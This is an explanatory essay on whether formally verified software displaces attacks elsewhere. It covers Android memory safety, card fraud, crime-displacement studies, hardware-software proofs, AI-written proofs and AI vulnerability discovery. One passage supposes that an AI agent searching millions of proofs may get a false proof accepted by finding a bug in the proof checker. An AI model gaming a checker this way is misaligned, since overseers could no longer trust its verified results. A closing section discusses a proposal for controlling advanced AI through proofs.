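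DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. PROVERS, a newer DARPA programme, aims to make proof tools usable by ordinary developers. It will use red-team analysis to show that its software is more secure, according to a Collins Aerospace presentation (2024). There do not yet seem to be public results as detailed as those from HACMS.

The nearest recent equivalent is the audit behind seL4 17.0.0, but it did not measure how easily an attacker could use the flaws it found to take control of a complete system.

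### Android and zero-day attacks

So few verified systems have a public attack history that it helps to look at other cases where a defence removed one kind of attack on a large scale. The closest technically is Android, where Google now writes much of the new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, whose compiler rejects many programs that could misuse memory. Fisher and colleagues count type systems like Rust's as a formal method, although they guarantee much less than a proof of functional correctness.

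Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and from 76% of all Android vulnerabilities to 35%. By 2024 there were fewer than 50, or 24% of the total, and in 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time.

A falling share does not show whether other flaws became more common, but the early figures allow a rough estimate:

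- 2019: 223 / 0.76 − 223 ≈ 70 other vulnerabilities
- 2022: 85 / 0.35 − 85 ≈ 158 other vulnerabilities

Memory-safety flaws fell by 138, while other reported flaws more than doubled. Based on the 2024 figures, there were at most about 155 other flaws that year, so the rise did not continue.

This looks like partial displacement, but the figures count reported flaws, not attacks, and researchers may have started looking for other kinds of bug as memory errors became harder to find. The other flaws also tended to be less serious. In 2022, memory errors made up about a third of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of those rated critical. Total harm could therefore fall even if the number of flaws did not.

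Some evidence about real attackers comes from zero-days, which are flaws they exploit before the software's developer has released a fix. In *Hello 0-Days, My Old Friend* (2025), Google's threat intelligence group counted 75 in 2024, down from 98 the year before. The number of exploited flaws fell by about a third in browsers and by about half in mobile devices. The share in business products, such as firewalls and remote-access equipment, rose from 37% to 44%.

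Attacks on business products fell slightly, from about 36 (37% of 98) to 33 (44% of 75). Their share rose because attacks on other products fell faster, so the higher share doesn't show that attackers moved from phones to firewalls. Between 2022 and 2023, attacks on business products had risen by about 64%, but attacks on phones, browsers and desktop systems also increased.

These counts include only detected attacks. Firewalls often can't run the monitoring software that companies use on ordinary computers, so investigators may miss more attacks there. The numbers are also small enough that one active group could change a year's total. They are consistent with some attackers moving to business products over several years, but they can't show that better phone or browser security caused that shift.

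### Chip cards and stolen cryptocurrency

Payment cards have better records because banks count their losses. Britain introduced chip cards with PINs between about 2004 and 2006. A thief then needed the PIN to use a stolen card in most British shops, and the chip was much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe. The table gives losses on British cards in millions of pounds, from figures published by the UK Cards Association and its predecessor. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

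| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards lost, stolen or intercepted in the post | 187 | 64 | 53 |
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 48 |
| Purchases without the card present | 151 | 328 | 227 |
| Identity theft | 37 | 47 | 38 |
| Total | 505 | 610 | 365 |

Between 2004 and 2008, losses from missing cards fell by £123 million, but losses from purchases made online, by post or by telephone rose by £177 million. Counterfeit fraud rose too, because criminals could copy a British card's magnetic stripe and use the copy in countries where shops did not check the chip. Anyone judging the new chip cards in 2008 might have concluded that fraud had moved and grown.

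By 2010, total losses were 28% lower than in 2004. More countries had adopted chips by then, and banks had improved their checks on online purchases, which closed some of the routes criminals had moved to. Online shopping was also growing quickly throughout the period, so fraud without a card present would probably have risen even without chips. The table therefore can't show how much of the increase was displacement, but it does show that whether fraud appears to have moved or been prevented can depend on the period measured.

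Cryptocurrency theft has shifted from flaws in code towards stolen keys and deceived users, although the size of the shift is uncertain. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that thieves took $3.8 billion in 2022, about 82% of it from decentralised finance services, which run largely on smart contracts. It counted $2.2 billion stolen in 2024, 44% of it through compromised private keys. The first percentage describes the victims and the second describes the method, so the difference between them doesn't measure the shift.

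TRM Labs, another analysis company, attributed more than 80% of the $2.1 billion stolen in the first half of 2025 to attacks on infrastructure, such as stolen keys and altered websites, and 12% to flaws in protocols. But the Bybit theft alone accounted for about $1.5 billion. Without it, infrastructure attacks would account for $0.2 billion or somewhat more, and protocol flaws for about $0.25 billion. One theft can therefore make a roughly even split look like a large shift away from attacking code. The totals also don't show how much money verified contracts protected, or whether the thieves had tried to attack such contracts first.

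### Displacement in criminology

Criminologists have measured displacement much more often than computer security researchers have. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular place, such as better locks or cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations of crime beyond the places or offences that the measures targeted. About 26% showed displacement, meaning that crime had moved or changed form, and about 27% showed the opposite, meaning that crime had fallen there too.

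The 26% is a share of observations, not the share of prevented crimes that happened somewhere else. In studies where the amounts could be compared, the displaced crime was usually smaller than the reduction, so the measures still had an overall benefit.

These results are evidence against the assumption that determined offenders always find another way. Spillover benefits could also occur in computing. An attacker who does not know which systems use a verified component might avoid a whole group of them, or an organisation that adopts a verified kernel might improve its other defences at the same time.

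But the analogy is limited. A burglar has to travel to another street and learn which houses are empty, whereas an attacker can scan systems around the world and buy an exploit that someone else wrote. Fisher and colleagues cite the Phoenix kit from 2010, which combined attacks on ten known vulnerabilities so that less skilled people could use them. Because switching is easier for attackers than for burglars, displacement should be more common than in the burglary studies.

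Displaced attacks may also be harder to find. Evaluations of crime prevention mostly look at nearby streets or similar offences. If a company verifies its software and the attackers start bribing employees at another company, a similar study would miss the displacement. The 26% is therefore a poor estimate of displacement in computing, but it is a reason to measure displacement rather than assume it.

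### The economic claim and its alternative

Klein and colleagues argue that formal proof could eliminate almost all known classes of software attack and make the remaining attacks so expensive that the market for malware might collapse.

In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of Kry10, a company that builds systems on seL4, describes security as an economic argument. The goal, in his account, is to make a system so costly to attack that "adversaries focus elsewhere". On this view, the system's owner succeeds if attacks move elsewhere.

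Both could be right about different stages of adoption. When few systems use verified software, an attacker who gives up on one of them has many others to choose from. If nearly every system used it, attackers would have fewer easy targets, and sellers of exploits would have fewer customers. Even then, Klein and colleagues' prediction would depend on what phishing, stolen passwords and insiders cost an attacker. If these stay cheap, criminals who use malware could stay in business by switching to them.

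The evidence so far supports the first part of their claim better than the second. In HACMS, careful design and verification made familiar software attacks by a capable team fail, but the project did not establish how much effort the excluded routes would have taken or whether attackers would have made that effort. In Android, a whole class of flaws declined sharply without an equal increase in others of the same severity. We still don't know where the people who used to exploit those flaws went.

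### Data that would decide between them

A useful study would compare losses before and after verification, both through the route it closes and through other routes. It would also need similar organisations that did not adopt verified software, because attacks rise and fall for many other reasons. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson developed a measure for crime prevention in 2003 that one could adapt. Let A be losses through the closed route, B losses through the routes attackers might switch to, and C losses in the comparison group. With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after, the weighted displacement quotient is

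(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Suppose losses through the closed route fall from $100 million to $20 million, losses through other routes rise from $50 million to $70 million, and losses in the comparison group stay at $100 million. The quotient is

(0.7 − 0.5) / (0.2 − 1.0) = −0.25

Losses equal to a quarter of the reduction have therefore reappeared through other routes. A value of −1 would mean that the full amount had moved, and a value below −1 would mean that the defence had increased total losses. If A has fallen, a positive value would mean that other losses fell too.

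To collect these figures, investigators would have to record how each attacker got in, record failed attempts where possible, and publish the number of systems at risk. B would have to include phishing, physical attacks and losses at other organisations that attackers might choose instead. It would also have to cover several years, as the card figures show. Insurers and government agencies probably hold some of this information, but they rarely record whether the software involved had a proof.

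Red teams could supply the missing cost figures sooner. Researchers could build two versions of a partitioned system, one with a verified kernel and one with an ordinary kernel, and give several independent teams the same budget to attack each by any route, including hardware and staff. If verification raised the cost of the cheapest successful attack far beyond most criminals' budgets, that would support Klein and colleagues. If the teams soon broke into the verified version through a password or a network card for almost the same cost as the ordinary version, real attackers would probably do the same.

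## Extending proofs to more layers, and how AI changes the cost

Developers can close a route that a proof leaves open by extending the proof to cover it, which means replacing an assumption with a theorem. Suppose one proof shows that a program is correct on any processor that follows the instruction set architecture (ISA), and another shows that a particular chip follows it:

behaviours(program on ISA) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

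behaviours(program on chip) ⊆ behaviours(program on ISA)

Together, the two proofs show that the program meets its specification on that chip. If both use the same formal description of the ISA, a mistake in that description no longer matters, because it only connects the proofs. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* that bugs arise where the developers of adjacent layers make subtly different assumptions. Proving both layers against one model of the interface exposes these differences.

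### Software and hardware in one theorem

CakeML is a programming language whose compiler has a correctness proof in the HOL4 proof assistant. The compiler originally targeted processors such as x86 and Arm, which have no correctness proof, so its theorem had to assume that the hardware behaved as described. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) designed a simple processor called Silver, proved it correct, adapted the compiler to it and ran the system on an FPGA. The resulting theorem covers the execution of programs as large as a compiler, down to the processor's circuit design. It still assumes that the tools that turn the design into a working circuit are correct, and it doesn't cover timing leaks.

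Erbsen and colleagues at MIT verified a small device that switches a light on and off in response to network packets. Their theorem, checked in Coq, covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and a RISC-V processor. It guarantees that the device's inputs and outputs follow the specification, so a malformed packet can't take over the device. Like the CakeML theorem, it leaves out timing. Two team members, Erbsen and Chlipala, later worked with Lau on the processor whose timing proof exposed a mistake in its hardware-software contract.

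Knox and Parfait include timing from the start. Anish Athalye and colleagues built these frameworks, published in 2022 and 2024, to verify hardware security modules, which are small devices that hold a secret and perform a few operations with it. The attacker controls the wires going into the device and observes the wires coming out at every clock cycle. To prove that the device leaks nothing extra, the developer supplies an emulator, an imaginary device that doesn't contain the secret. It can only call the operations in the specification and see their results. The proof must show that

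for all secrets k and attacker actions a: wires(device(k), a) = wires(emulator(spec(k)), a)

If the emulator can reproduce every signal at the right time, the signals reveal no more than the specified results do. VRASED+ would fail this test because its tag comparison leaked information through its timing. The emulator receives only "accepted" or "rejected" from the specification, so it couldn't reproduce that timing.

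| System | Size | What the proof still assumes or omits |
|---|---|---|
| CakeML on Silver | Programs as large as a compiler, on a proof-of-concept processor | Circuit-building tools and memory work correctly; timing omitted |
| MIT light controller | One small application with its drivers, compiler and processor | Circuit-building tools and external devices work correctly; timing omitted |
| Knox, one-time password token | 2,950 lines of Verilog (a hardware language), 360 of C and assembly | The circuit behaves as designed; power use and faults omitted |
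| Parfait, certificate-signing device | 13,500 lines of Verilog, 2,300 of software | The circuit behaves as designed; power use and faults omitted |

The specification for Parfait's signing device is only 40 lines long, so a reviewer can read all of it. But the device runs one fixed application on a simple processor, and the attacker can't run programs on it, whereas a cloud server has to run strangers' programs on a processor whose design is secret.

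Amazon has verified a smaller part of such a server. In December 2025 it announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on its Graviton5 servers. Amazon separated this job from its larger hypervisor and proved properties of the component in Isabelle/HOL. The proof relies on a model of the processor, so it can't rule out leaks through speculative execution or memory faults in the actual chip. Time protection for seL4 has the same limit.

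### Böhme's loop of proofs and attacks

Böhme argues that no series of extensions can ever be complete. Nobody can list in advance every property that a secure system needs. Every model describes the system at some level of detail, and an attacker may be able to work below that level. Developers also have to trust the tools that check their work, and checking those tools requires other tools. Böhme therefore proposes treating a proof as one step in a loop:

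1. Prove that the system has the required properties under the stated assumptions.
2. Try to attack the real system.
3. If an attack succeeds, change the properties, assumptions or proof framework until the formal model recognises the vulnerability.
4. Fix the system, prove it again and return to step 2.

Step 3 distinguishes this loop from ordinary patching by requiring the vulnerable version to fail the improved proof before anyone fixes it. seL4's developers took a similar approach after Lyons's discovery, repeating the confidentiality proof with a fuller model of ARM.

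In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification was bound to fail because mathematicians come to trust a proof by discussing it, and nobody discusses long proofs about programs. Böhme suggests that the loop's systematic attempts to break verified systems could replace this discussion.

Defenders of verification can reply that each extension removes a class of attack for good. Böhme accepts much of this, calling seL4 and CompCert among the most secure systems ever built and agreeing that a proof excludes large classes of flaws. Constant-time code also supports the reply. Spectre and GoFetch showed that the leakage model was incomplete, but they didn't bring back the leaks that older proofs had ruled out. Code verified under the constant-time rules in 2015, for example, still has no secret-dependent branches.

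The two positions are compatible. Known attacks show which layer to add next, and a proof can then rule out all attacks of that kind, including ones nobody has tried. That protection lasts only while the new assumptions remain true. If a manufacturer adds an optimisation that breaks a hardware contract, an attack the proof had ruled out can become possible again without any change to the software. Extending proofs in response to known attacks also protects users only if researchers find the attacks before criminals do, so its value depends on the costs of proving and attacking, both of which AI is reducing.

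### Proofs for 123 libraries

seL4's original proof took more than two person-years per thousand lines of C. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change these economics. Language models make mistakes, but a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far. Working with the verification company Theorem, researchers used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes libraries using small test programs. The researchers turned these test programs into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, or entry points, and inputs smaller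 than 64 MB. For each test program t, Claude had to prove that

for all inputs x under 64 MB: t(x) exits without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion

A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of these inputs. The proofs also apply to compiled code for RISC-V processors, so they cover bugs in the compiler and in the supporting code linked into the program, which would include a runtime bug like the one that affected lean-zip.

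Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a figure of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. It also reports that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Claude prepared fixes for the bugs.

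The guarantee for the "123 verified libraries" covers only the ways the test programs use them. Those programs use a single thread and call each library in particular ways, so an application that uses several threads, calls other functions or passes in a larger file gets no guarantee. A program that never crashes may also give wrong answers. A decompressor that always returned an empty file could satisfy the property, and so could an encryption routine that leaked its key through timing.

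The proofs also use different hardware and supporting software from most real installations. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, the usual Linux system library. The proofs use RISC-V and a simpler library called musl.

### Moving the proofs to ordinary computers

The security companies Zellic and V12 started work on formally verifying x86 programs in mid-September 2026 and published their first results six weeks later. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) explains why x86 programs are harder to verify. Before a program's own code starts, glibc runs a long startup procedure that chooses fast routines for the particular processor. On the companies' test machine, glibc's string comparison routine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the RISC-V version in musl has 14 instructions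 and four jumps.

Their proof covers a small program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. It shows that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. The theorem allows glibc to crash during startup but limits what the program can output before then. It also assumes a specific processor model, a kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference with the process. The proof covers only one program on one configuration, so the gap between the 123 libraries and most people's computers remains wide.

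Other projects address the unverified callers that caused problems in libcrux and similar libraries. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) describes Accord, an AI-assisted system that writes down the permitted order of calls to a library and what each caller must guarantee, so that a reviewer can inspect these conditions. The researchers used Accord to establish memory safety for 259 C functions, but the guarantee holds only if callers meet the conditions.

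AI agents have also verified parts of liblzma, the compression library used by xz-utils. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, report 27 completed proofs about existing production code. The work exposed arithmetic on null pointers, which the C standard leaves undefined. In 2024, someone who had gained the xz-utils project's trust used the build process to hide a backdoor in its releases. Proofs like these would not have stopped that attack, because the backdoor did not enter through a mistake in the decoder.

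### Proofs of secrecy and constant-time behaviour

Two projects from November 2026 prove properties closer to what users of cryptography want. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google describe AI agents that verified security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The proofs connect the protocol to unmodified machine code for 64-bit Arm processors. Among the properties proved are forward secrecy, meaning that stealing current keys doesn't reveal earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become secret again after an attacker has stolen its keys.

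Verified Garbage (2026) is an experiment by experienced maintainers of cryptographic libraries. Language models wrote all its algorithms in assembly for six instruction sets, then proved in Lean that the code is correct and constant-time. Because the code is written directly in assembly, no compiler can add a secret-dependent branch, as Clang did in ML-KEM. The constant-time proof still depends on the leakage model, so a data-dependent prefetcher could leak secrets from the proven code.

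AI has made long proofs affordable:

| Proof | Code | Lines of proof | Main property |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | About 200,000 | Functional correctness |
| liblzma, largest function | 338 lines of C | 183,268 | Memory safety |
| Anthropic and Theorem, one program | 18,000 instructions | About 600,000 | No crash |
| libsignal | Machine code for the covered protocols | About 6.5 million | Protocol security |

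Line counts are a poor measure of a proof's difficulty, since AI-written proofs seem to be long-winded. The proof about one liblzma function, for example, is almost as long as the whole seL4 proof. The extra length matters little for trust, because people have to read the specification but not the proof.

### The parts that people still have to check

The libsignal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions, far fewer than 6.5 million but three times the length of seL4's C code. Developers can reuse the processor definitions for other programs, which spreads out the work of checking them, but not a description of what Signal in particular should guarantee.

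In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that because proofs now take less work, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right model. Their company sells this kind of work, but the errors in Cryspen's specifications support the argument. AI can write both specifications and proofs, so the same misunderstanding could appear in both. Verified Garbage's developers used AI to write their specifications and then had people review them. Reviewers can also check a standard algorithm's specification against published test results, but no such results exist for a new application's security policy.

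The proof checker deserves more suspicion when AI writes the proofs. Lean's kernel accepted false proofs in 2026, although Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a small verified checker. An AI agent that tries millions of proofs and succeeds whenever the checker accepts one may find a bug in the checker without anyone intending it to. Developers who use AI should therefore take the precautions recommended for proofs from strangers.

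### The cost of finding flaws

AI is also making unproved software easier to attack. In February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, with little or no prompting. Two months later, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, according to Hackread's *Claude Mythos AI Identified 10,000+ Software Vulnerabilities in One Month*.

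These totals show how quickly models can search, but not what a working attack costs. On the page that tracks its disclosures, Anthropic (2026) counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw as a "candidate" before security firms check it. Some confirmed flaws are hard to exploit, and an attacker may need several to take control of a modern phone.

Market prices would be a better guide. Böhme cites research that found that, by 2021, two brokers' prices for a complete attack on an Android phone or iPhone had settled at $2.5 million to $3 million. Another broker later offered $20 million, which a Google security director took as a sign that defences were working. If AI makes such attacks much cheaper to develop, the prices should eventually fall.

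These counts cover only software, so they don't show how easily AI can find a new timing channel or processor flaw. Finding one usually requires measurements on real chips, but tools such as Revizor already automate much of that work, so a model that can run them might reduce the effort considerably. The attack on HAWK showed that mathematical assumptions are vulnerable.

The difference matters because a proof's value depends on the cost of the routes it leaves open. Suppose attackers can use a software flaw or a hardware attack, and the proof removes the software route. Suppose also that the number of attackers whose prize is worth more than x is proportional to 1/x. The table uses 100 as the number who attack before AI when there is no proof.

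| Cost of software flaw | Cost of hardware attack | Attackers without proof | Attackers with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $400,000 | 100 | 25 |
| $10,000 | $400,000 | 1,000 | 25 |
| $10,000 | $40,000 | 1,000 | 250 |

If AI reduces only the cost of software flaws, the proof becomes more valuable because it stops 975 attackers instead of 75. If AI also makes the hardware attack ten times cheaper, the proof still stops three quarters of attackers, but the other 250 outnumber the original 100. Owners would then need to extend the proof just to return to the earlier level of risk.

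Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate verification, security would no longer have to depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Galois sells verification, but its argument is sound for software. An attacker with a better model can find flaws that earlier searches missed, but can't find a violation of a true theorem while its assumptions hold. This gives defenders an advantage, although the same model may make those assumptions easier to break.

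### Proofs about the physical world

In *Provably safe systems*, a 2023 paper about controlling advanced AI, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extending proofs much further. Hardware would run only programs with a proof that they meet required safety conditions. There would also be proofs about the hardware itself, including how it responds to physical tampering. For example, a chip might erase its keys if someone opened its case.

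Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for proving what a real object will do. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) similarly argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof of an AI system's safety needs a model of the world, and somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort directly on identifying threats.

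Hatfield-Dodds's example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove that the DNA they make is safe for people. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so nobody can write the required specification. He says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Omohundro replies that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern ordinary events on Earth, and that engineers have reliable models for materials, fluids and electronics. He also points out that designers can choose designs that are easier to verify, instead of having to verify arbitrary systems, and can prove that a specified class of attackers can't break them.

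The appeal to fundamental physics seems weak. Rowhammer involved no unknown physical laws, yet it violated a model of memory that programmers had relied on for decades. Engineers can't calculate a memory chip's behaviour from particle physics, so they use approximations that work under particular conditions. An attacker can look for conditions in which those approximations fail.

The argument about design is stronger. Parfait's developers built a simple device instead of trying to verify an existing smart card, and proved that its signals leak nothing extra. Proving this for a commercial processor would be far harder. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to develop verified software and tools, and objects mainly to exaggerated claims about what this can achieve.

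The proposal is only partly feasible for a tamper-resistant chip. Developers could prove that once a sensor detects an intrusion, the chip erases its keys before sending any further output. They can't prove that the sensor will detect every drill, laser or chemical. They would have to test it against known methods and state which ones the guarantee covers. Detection also depends on the sensor's position. A sensor that protected only the processor would not have detected Battering RAM's board on the memory bus.
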